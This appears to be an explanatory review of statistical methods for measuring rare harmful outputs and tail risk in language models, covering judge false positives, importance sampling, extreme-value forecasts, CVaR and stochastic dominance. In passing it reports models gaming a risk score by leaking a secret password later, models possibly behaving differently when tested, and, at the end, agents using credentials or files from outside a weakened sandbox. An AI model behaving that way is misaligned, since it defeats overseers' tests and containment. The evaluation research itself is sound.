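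They first generated one answer per request by always taking the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), which makes the answer deterministic. Then they drew 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
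|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score the same on the first measure, five requests out of 313, but differ by 10 points on the second. With a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples, so which model looks safer depends on how many times people ask.

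The second column is equivalent to pass@*k* for failures, with *k* = 10,000. A request is almost certain to count whether its query risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2. Llama's 74.0% therefore shows that harmful answers are possible for most requests, but gives little information about how likely they are.

### False alarms from the judge

A judge's mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers to the same request is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A model that gave no harmful answers could therefore score about 63%, which is almost exactly Qwen's score.

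The result for Olmo-3-7B makes the simplest version of this explanation unlikely, in which the judge has the same false-positive rate for every model and request. That rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would typically have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests by itself. Even at that rate, about 68% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 56% of those to Qwen would have had a truly harmful answer.

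But false-positive rates can differ between models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3.0% for every other model. A judge may misclassify Llama's hedged answers more often than Olmo's refusals, and Olmo's result would then not put an upper limit on Llama's false-positive rate.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they did not measure their judge's false-positive rate. They used a judge from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which had compared it with human ratings of 1,361 responses. That is a reasonable check for estimating how well a jailbreak works on average, but the sample is far too small for measuring rare false positives. By the rule of three, even if the judge made no errors on 1,361 harmless responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.22%, which is 22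 times the rate that could produce Qwen's score.

The judge was also imperfect, giving an average score of 0.035 to the responses that people had rated completely harmless. The share of these responses that reached the 0.75 threshold could have been anywhere from zero, if every non-zero score was 0.25, to almost 5%, if every non-zero score was 0.75.

Other judges do no better on difficult material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels, and the best had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on two datasets. A different version of the StrongREJECT judge came second. Those rates would produce hundreds of false alarms per request in 10,000 samples, yet 82% of the requests to Olmo produced none. This is probably because the answers in the 10,000-sample experiment were easier to judge. Most were presumably plain refusals, whereas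 one of Mu's datasets leaves out refusals.

The increase from one answer to 10,000 is therefore probably mostly real, although the exact percentages are uncertain. The best check would be for people to read the flagged answers, starting with requests that have only one or two. A false alarm could change the result for those requests, and there is very little to read.

When there are too many flagged answers to read, a formula can correct the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard one, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in terms of the false-positive rate is:

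true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-positive rate)

Correcting for the judge's overall error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard* (a false-positive rate of 2.3% and 76.4% of failures caught) turns a measured failure rate of 5% into 3.6%. A measured rate of 1% becomes −1.8%, which is impossible, so the judge is too inaccurate to measure a rate that low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. When failures are rare, missing half of them only halves the estimate, but false alarms can outnumber real failures many times over and so distort it more.

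### Sampling where failures are common

Even with a perfect judge, plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on harmless answers. At a query risk of 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples contain no failure. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the less safe version's, the estimate from *k* samples is:

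estimated query risk = (1/*k*) × sum over the samples of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 if not, regardless of severity. The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the sample's weight. If the less safe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the original model has two possible harmful answers to a request, A and B, with a combined probability of 0.0001. The less safe version gives one or the other half the time. This is what we would expect from 100 samples:

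| Answer | Original model | Less safe version | Weight | Expected number | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.30 | 0.000267 | 30 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.50 | | 50 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the correct query risk. A set of 100 samples from the original model would have a 99% chance of containing no harmful answer.

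The method can give badly wrong estimates if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the less safe version gives B half the time but A only once in 10,000 samples. B's weight is now 0.00004 and A's is 0.8. About 99% of the time, 100 samples contain no A, and the estimate is around 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the other 1%, one A appears and the estimate is about 0.008, 80 times the true value. The estimates are still correct on average, but almost every one is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

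On the StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues found that 1,000 weighted samples generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 plain ones. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested 20 leading questions for each of two other failures, flattering agreement and made-up facts. The reduction was larger for flattering agreement, which was the rarer of the two.

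These comparisons can only check estimates of risks large enough to measure by plain sampling. If 10 of 10,000 plain samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the query risk runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which no direct test could confirm, so it could be right or a case of under-coverage.

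Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, reran the importance sampling on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and averaged the estimates from five runs:

| Kind of request | Harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples | Harmful answers in the importance sampling rerun | Error of importance sampling | Error of the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 44% | 16% |
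| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% | 26% |

The rerun's errors are only weak evidence against importance sampling, because its sampling distribution should have produced harmful answers more often than the original model but produced them about as often or less often. The first two rates are also high enough to estimate by plain sampling. Averaging five plain runs of 1,024 samples each would typically miss them by about 10%, a smaller error than either method achieved.

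The other method, Weighted Ensemble, samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through the answers and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then continues more copies of those that seem likely to fail and fewer of the rest, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The main advantage is that the samples remain usable if someone later widens the definition of failure. In a test with a very small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which raised the true rate from about 0.004% to 0.029%. Reusing the old importance samples underestimated the new rate by 58%, while Weighted Ensemble's errors were between 1% and 14%.

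An estimate of exactly zero is especially doubtful. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often random inputs make a small model produce a particular token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no example of the rarest events and returned zero. The best of the other methods depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, a method that tended to overestimate could beat one with less bias. A team deciding whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release also has reason to prefer overestimates to underestimates.

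### From one request to many

The query risk for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk for another. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Many rewrites changed the estimated query risk by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated query risk was about 1 in a million for one request, but 19% for one of its rewrites. In a direct check on 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewrites.

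A company that expects *n* queries therefore needs to know about the riskiest of them, which its test set probably doesn't contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast its query risk (which they call elicitation probability) from a much smaller test. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the query risk *p* of every test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
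2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line: ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, which makes the line in step 2 straight.

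A straight line on this scale has a simple meaning. If we write the query risk as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a query risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a query risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast keeps shrinking it by a third:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest query |
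|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from the test and the other three from the assumption that the line stays straight.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the *n* queries once. This chance can be high even if no query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a query risk of 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

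They tested the forecasts on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts are therefore close enough to be useful, but some are not, and there are no error bars to show which. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk.

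Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful answer, because a developer can calculate that without sampling. A model could give the same information in many other ways, so this probability can greatly understate the query risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts still worked well, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

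Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could supply better query risks for such forecasts. They tried a simpler forecast, using 30% of their 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest query risk among the rest. If *F*(τ) is the share of test queries with a query risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the remaining queries were mostly new wordings of requests already in the 30%. Each request had 25 rewrites, and a random split put some in both parts for nearly every request. Without a fitted tail, the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest query risk in the test.

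### When future queries differ from the test

All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries and that the model will respond to them the same way. The second assumption may be false if the model can tell that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. They checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion queries spans six.

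Even when test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in use, a small test can miss an important part of it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. The line through the ten highest test scores would then be fitted only to other types of prompt, so extending it would give a forecast that is too low.

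Schwarzer and Niekum separate this error from two others. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, and a curved tail can push it either way. This may explain why their results differ from those of Jones and colleagues. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

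They propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. In a simple navigation game, it reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it 15-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error 3.2-fold.

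A model trained this way might learn to score well without becoming safer. In the password game, the risk score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none. By the rule of three, the trained model's leak rate on those prompts could still be as high as about 0.04%, if the replies were independent. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the new inputs they tested were all of the kinds used in training.

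Another approach is to specify the distribution of prompts exactly and make claims only about that distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RARETRAP, which only requires sending prompts and reading replies. It generates random 40-token prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model and looks for replies that waste computing power by running to extreme lengths or repeating themselves endlessly.

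RARETRAP breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the longest 10% of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The method then varied the prompts behind those replies to collect more replies of at least that length. The longest 10% of the new set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest 10% of the next had at least 8,118. In the last set, about 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives the probability for the original distribution:

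0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 replies. The same number of plain samples would contain about one reply of that length, too few for a useful estimate. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases and found close agreement on average, but they don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

The results also depend heavily on the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and on 0.93% of prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their numbers for comparing models on the same prompts, and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

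A forecast about actual use should be based on test queries from actual use, such as a trial release. Those queries still won't reflect attackers who later adapt or users who find new purposes for the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release as real queries arrive, so that it depends less on how well the original test set matched them.

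## Measuring how bad the worst outcomes are

To measure how bad the worst outcomes are, an evaluator needs a loss scale, which is a rule that gives worse outcomes higher numbers. Money works well as the unit when failures have a known cost. For most other harms, evaluators start with ordered labels such as mild, moderate and severe. They then have to decide who assigns the labels and how much worse each label is than the one before.

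### From labels to losses

Medicine has the most developed severity scales. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that taking the action would cause severe harm, and 9 means that omitting it would. Ratings of 2 and 8 mean moderate harm, 3 and 7 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 mean no harm.

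Advice from individual AI systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. A scale that rates only what a model writes would miss most of these errors and give a perfect score to a model that refuses every question.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) uses a scale of that kind. It adds up hand-set weights for risky phrases in a reply, including treatment instructions and advice to seek emergency care. One test prompt describes a severe headache with nausea and blurred vision and asks whether to go to the emergency room. Answering yes scores as riskier than evading the question, although it is probably the safer advice. Doshi acknowledges that the score does not measure whether advice is correct.

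Raters also disagree, and the rule for settling disagreements can change the results a great deal. Wu and colleagues count a harm as severe only if all three physicians do, and otherwise move it down one level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) keeps the more severe label when two clinicians disagree on its five-level scale, which runs from no harm to death. If each rater independently recognises a truly severe harm 80% of the time, three raters would all label it severe 51% of the time, while at least one of two would do so 96% of the time. The first rule reduces false alarms and the second reduces missed harms, so severe-harm rates from the two are not comparable.

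Turning severity labels into numbers requires a further judgement about how much worse severe harm is than mild harm. Suppose one model causes mild harm in 10% of cases and another causes severe harm in 1%. If severe harm counts four times as much as mild harm, as it does in Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, the first model has the higher expected loss (0.10 against 0.04). If it counts 20 times as much, the second model has the higher expected loss (0.20 against 0.10).

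*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates the likelihood and severity of harm separately, each from 1 to 7, so a near-certain nuisance can be distinguished from a remote chance of death. Multiplying the two ratings would lose this distinction, because both harms would score 7 (7 × 1 and 1 × 7).

### Value at risk and CVaR

Once every outcome has a loss *L*, two standard measures from finance describe the bad end of the distribution. At a confidence level α, such as 95%, they are:

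VaR = the smallest *x* for which the probability that *L* ≤ *x* is at least α

CVaR = VaR + (average of max(*L* − VaR, 0)) ÷ (1 − α)

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. At the 95% level, at least 95% of outcomes are no worse than the VaR. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss among the worst 5% of outcomes.

The CVaR formula also handles a cutoff that falls in the middle of a group of equal losses. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with returns, restated here with losses. A model loses 1 with a probability of 4%, 0.5 with a probability of 8%, and nothing otherwise. The worst 10% of cases consists of all of the 4% and three-quarters of the 8%, so the CVaR at the 90% level is (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5) ÷ 0.10 = 0.7. With a VaR of 0.5, the formula also gives 0.7.

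Value at risk (VaR) depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it works with ordered labels, as in "95% of answers do at most mild harm". Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is an average over the worst outcomes, so it needs a numerical score for each one.

The model with the lower mean loss can have the worse tail. In an invented example, Model E always loses 2, while Model F loses 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so F's mean loss is 1.

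| Average loss among | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| all cases (the mean) | 2 | 1 |
| the worst 50% | 2 | 2 |
| the worst 20% | 2 | 5 |
| the worst 10% | 2 | 10 |
| the worst 5% | 2 | 10 |

F has the lower mean, but E has the lower CVaR at the 95% level. E's VaR at that level is also lower, at 2 compared with 10 for F. At the 90% level, however, F's VaR is 0, because exactly 90% of its outcomes have a loss of 0. It would still be 0 if the other 10% each had a loss of a million, because VaR shows where the tail begins, not how bad the outcomes in it are.

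CVaR can also add no information beyond the mean. The worst 20% of F's cases contain all of its failures plus some harmless cases, so their average loss is the mean divided by 0.2. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if failures are rarer than the chosen tail share, CVaR rises and falls exactly with the mean. CVaR at the 95% level therefore ranks models that fail in fewer than 5% of cases just as the mean does, which is why it could not separate models C and D in the first section. Their average losses over the worst 1% of cases do differ, at 1 for C and 5 for D.

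Measuring a tail share small enough to be informative takes many runs, because the worst 1% of 1,000 runs is only ten runs. Bourigault and colleagues reduce the number of model calls needed for workflows in which a model reviews its answer several times. They restart the workflow from chosen intermediate steps and make more calls at the steps whose uncertainty affects CVaR most. In six-call reviews of financial calculations, the mean squared error was up to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs using the same number of calls. The tests used saved probabilities of the models' responses, so they don't show how much the method would help with a live model. In three-call reviews, a version designed to estimate the mean was more accurate in 15 of 16 settings, largely because failures were often rarer than the tail share.

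No formula gives the right tail share for a particular use. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model to work at several CVaR levels but offers no rule for choosing between them. It suggests estimating the level from people's choices. An operator could start with request volume. In a service that handles 1,000 requests a day, the worst 0.1% is about one request a day.

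### Whether averages hide the tail in practice

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk. They ran 11 models once on each of 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every answer for four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The calculation has four steps:

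1. Convert each judge's ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm.
2. Combine the three judges with a formula that leans towards the highest score. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 become 0.50, although their mean is 0.30.
3. Convert each combined score *h* to −ln(1 − *h*) and add up the four results. The sum is the answer's log-risk.
4. Calculate the mean log-risk over the 901 prompts and the CVaR at the 95% level.

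| Model | Mean | CVaR | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
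| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

The table does not support the claim. Whenever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times the other's. Among pairs of models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest difference in CVaR is 13%, between gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large.

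The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Their CVaR values differ by 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the errors are independent, though it may be smaller because both models answered the same prompts. Another pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the 95% interval for their difference in CVaR runs from −0.23 to 1.25, although Abhishek and colleagues present this pair as a "decision flip" between the mean and CVaR.

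One reason for the agreement is that the mean includes the tail. The worst 5% of prompts contribute 0.05 × 1.69 = 0.084 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean of 0.158, or more than half. For Llama 3.1 405B, they contribute about a fifth. These 11 models also differ so much in overall harm that the more harmful ones tend to be more harmful across the whole distribution. Averages can still hide tail risk, as models E and F show, but anyone choosing among these 11 would lose very little by using the mean.

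The choice of judges affected the order of the models more than the choice between the mean and CVaR. Leaving out Claude or Gemini as a judge reversed the CVaR order of three of the 55 pairs of models, while switching from CVaR to the mean reversed one. Claude and Gemini were also among the models tested. Abhishek and colleagues warn that their scores depend on the judges and that a model can score low on harm by refusing to answer.

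The scale also affects how far apart models appear. Before conversion to log-risk, the score for any kind of harm runs from 0 to 1, and its CVaR is 0.962 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.998 for Llama 3.1 405B. On the log scale, these nearly equal values become 3.50 and 8.40. Abhishek and colleagues call both scores "ordinally meaningful", meaning that only their order carries information. If so, neither a twofold difference nor an average of the worst scores has a clear meaning.

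The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, with one answer to each, so a single unlucky answer or a false alarm from a judge can raise a model's CVaR.

The breakdown by kind of harm is more informative than the totals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly the same CVaR, but unreliable claims account for 33% of Claude's tail risk and bias for 26%. For Gemini, the figures are 18% and 35%, so a developer would need different fixes for the two models.

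### Trying to measure the shape of the tail

Two models could have the same mean and the same CVaR but differ in how much worse their outcomes could get. Extreme value theory describes this with a tail index, ξ. Above a high threshold, many distributions approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than *y* is:

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

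Here σ sets the scale. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). With σ = 1, the chance that a score already above the threshold exceeds it by more than 10 is zero if ξ is −0.1, about 1 in 22,000 if ξ is 0, and 1 in 36 if ξ is 0.5.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index separates language models that look the same on other measures. Before the main runs, Zhou fixed a protocol with five conditions for comparing two models:

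1. The 95% interval for the difference in mean scores lies within ±0.10.
2. The 95% interval for the difference in CVaR at the 90% level lies within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution passes a test of fit for both models.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points.

If a pair met all five conditions, its tail indices also had to differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals could not overlap. The first two conditions require evidence that the models are nearly equal, which is stricter than failing to find a difference.

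The number of scores above the threshold that each model needs is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² ÷ (difference in ξ)²

This number of scores gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary test at the 5% level. Detecting a difference of 0.10 when ξ is near 0 takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, that requires 31,400 prompts per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires 125,600.

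Zhou ran four open-weight models on 30,000 prompts each: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text, and a classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity probability. Three apparent findings turned out to be false:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to Qwen's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, although it passed the test of fit.
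- All four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. Detoxify's scores cannot exceed 1, and many toxic completions pile up just below that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), every estimate fell between −0.18 and 0.
- At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and met every requirement except stability. The difference did not hold up at nearby thresholds.

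Zhou gives the main results for the 99th percentile. Five of the six pairs failed the conditions for equal means or CVaR, so their tail shapes were not compared. The three pairs with Mistral-Nemo differed clearly on both measures. The other two had similar means, but their CVaR estimates were too uncertain to show that they were equal. The remaining pair was Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required difference of 0.10, and the intervals overlapped.

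This final comparison was weaker than planned. Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data, because it was the only threshold at which the distribution fitted all four models. That left 300 scores per model (1% of 30,000 prompts), fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. By the formula above, 300 scores per model give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.23. The result therefore does not show whether the two tails differ in shape.

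Zhou also rescored the completions by how improbable their words were under a language model. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds tried, so Zhou stopped that analysis before comparing any tail indices.

Tail shape would matter most for predicting outcomes worse than any in the test, but few benchmarks have enough data to estimate it. With SHARP's 45 worst prompts per model, two tail indices would have to differ by about 0.6 to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The mean and CVaR, reported with their uncertainty, are a much safer choice for most reports.

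### When every reasonable summary agrees

The choice between the mean, VaR and CVaR matters only if they could favour different models. Stochastic dominance is a way to check this by comparing whole distributions. A model has first-order dominance over another if, at every level of loss, its chance of an outcome at least that bad is no higher, and at some level is lower. Take two invented models:

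| Chance of harm that is at least | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 10% | 15% |
| moderate | 4% | 6% |
| severe | 1% | 3% |

G dominates H. As long as worse labels get higher losses, G has the lower mean loss, and its VaR and CVaR are never higher than H's at any level, so we don't have to decide whether severe harm counts four times or 20 times as much as mild harm. If G's rate of severe harm were 4%, G would no longer dominate H, and the comparison would depend on those weights.

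Second-order dominance can settle some of the remaining cases. It requires that CVaR be no higher at every level, from the mean of all cases down to the very worst. Compare model E, which always loses 2, with a model J that loses nothing half the time and 5 otherwise:

| | Model E | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of losing more than 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Mean loss | 2 | 2.5 |
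| Average loss in the worst 50% | 2 | 5 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% | 2 | 5 |

Neither J nor E has first-order dominance over the other, because J is less likely to lose anything and E is less likely to lose more than 2. But E has the lower CVaR at every level, so it has second-order dominance over J. Anyone who is risk-averse, meaning that each additional unit of loss matters to them at least as much as the one before, should prefer E. Someone who cares only about how often any loss occurs could prefer J.

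*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023; published at ICML 2024) brought second-order dominance into language-model evaluation and lists which measures of risk are consistent with it. CVaR is consistent at every level, but standard deviation is not. For example, a model that loses 1 in 80% of cases and nothing otherwise is clearly better than one that always loses 1, yet its mean plus standard deviation is higher, at 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 compared with 1. VaR agrees with first-order dominance but can contradict second-order dominance. A model that always loses 1 has second-order dominance over F, yet its VaR at the 90% level is 1 and F's is 0.

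Neither E nor F dominates the other in either sense. F has the lower average loss if we average over more than the worst half of cases, and E does if we average over less. More data would not resolve this, because we already know the exact distributions. The choice depends on how much extra average loss someone would accept to avoid the occasional loss of 10.

Real distributions often cross, so that neither model is better at every percentile. Nitsure and colleagues therefore use a relaxed test that always produces an order. For the first-order version, they compare the two models at each percentile, square the differences, and calculate what share of the total comes from percentiles where each model is worse. E is worse than F by 2 at 90% of percentiles, which contributes 0.9 × 2² = 3.6. F is worse by 8 at the other 10%, which contributes 0.1 × 8² = 6.4. E ranks first because its share is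 smaller, at 36% compared with 64% for F.

The second-order version applies the same calculation to running totals of the losses, starting from the worst case. E's share is then 61% and F's is 39%, so F ranks first. This version is meant to be more sensitive to risk, but it favours F despite F's worse tail because the running totals give a lot of weight to the overall mean. A complete ranking still contains a judgement about risk, even if the formula makes it hard to see.

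In their main experiment, Nitsure and colleagues ranked 12 models on how well they followed instructions, using eight automatic measures. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others, and close to last by every other method. This is good evidence against win rates but weaker evidence against averages. A model that narrowly wins nine comparisons and loses the tenth very badly has a 90% win rate, but the size of that loss would show in its average score.

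The choice of dominance test made almost no difference to the toxicity rankings. Nitsure and colleagues collected about 200,000 completions from each of five models, and the first- and second-order tests ranked the models identically on the full set of prompts. Having the classifier score the prompt along with the generated text, instead of the generated text alone, made more difference and moved Falcon 40B from fourth place to second.

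Later work extends the approach to several measures at once. Suppose two models each give inaccurate answers in 5% of cases and toxic answers in 5%. The first model's inaccurate answers are always the toxic ones, while the second model's never are, so the first gives a bad answer in 5% of cases and the second in 10%. Separate tests of accuracy and toxicity would find no difference. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a relaxed first-order test that compares the joint distributions and can take such patterns into account. The test requires item-by-item records of every measure, since separate averages do not show which failures happened together.

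## Reading a published safety rate: a worked example

Developers often publish safety results as bare percentages, without the item-by-item records needed for the earlier checks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports one such result. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach, and Anthropic tested its models in one that had been deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

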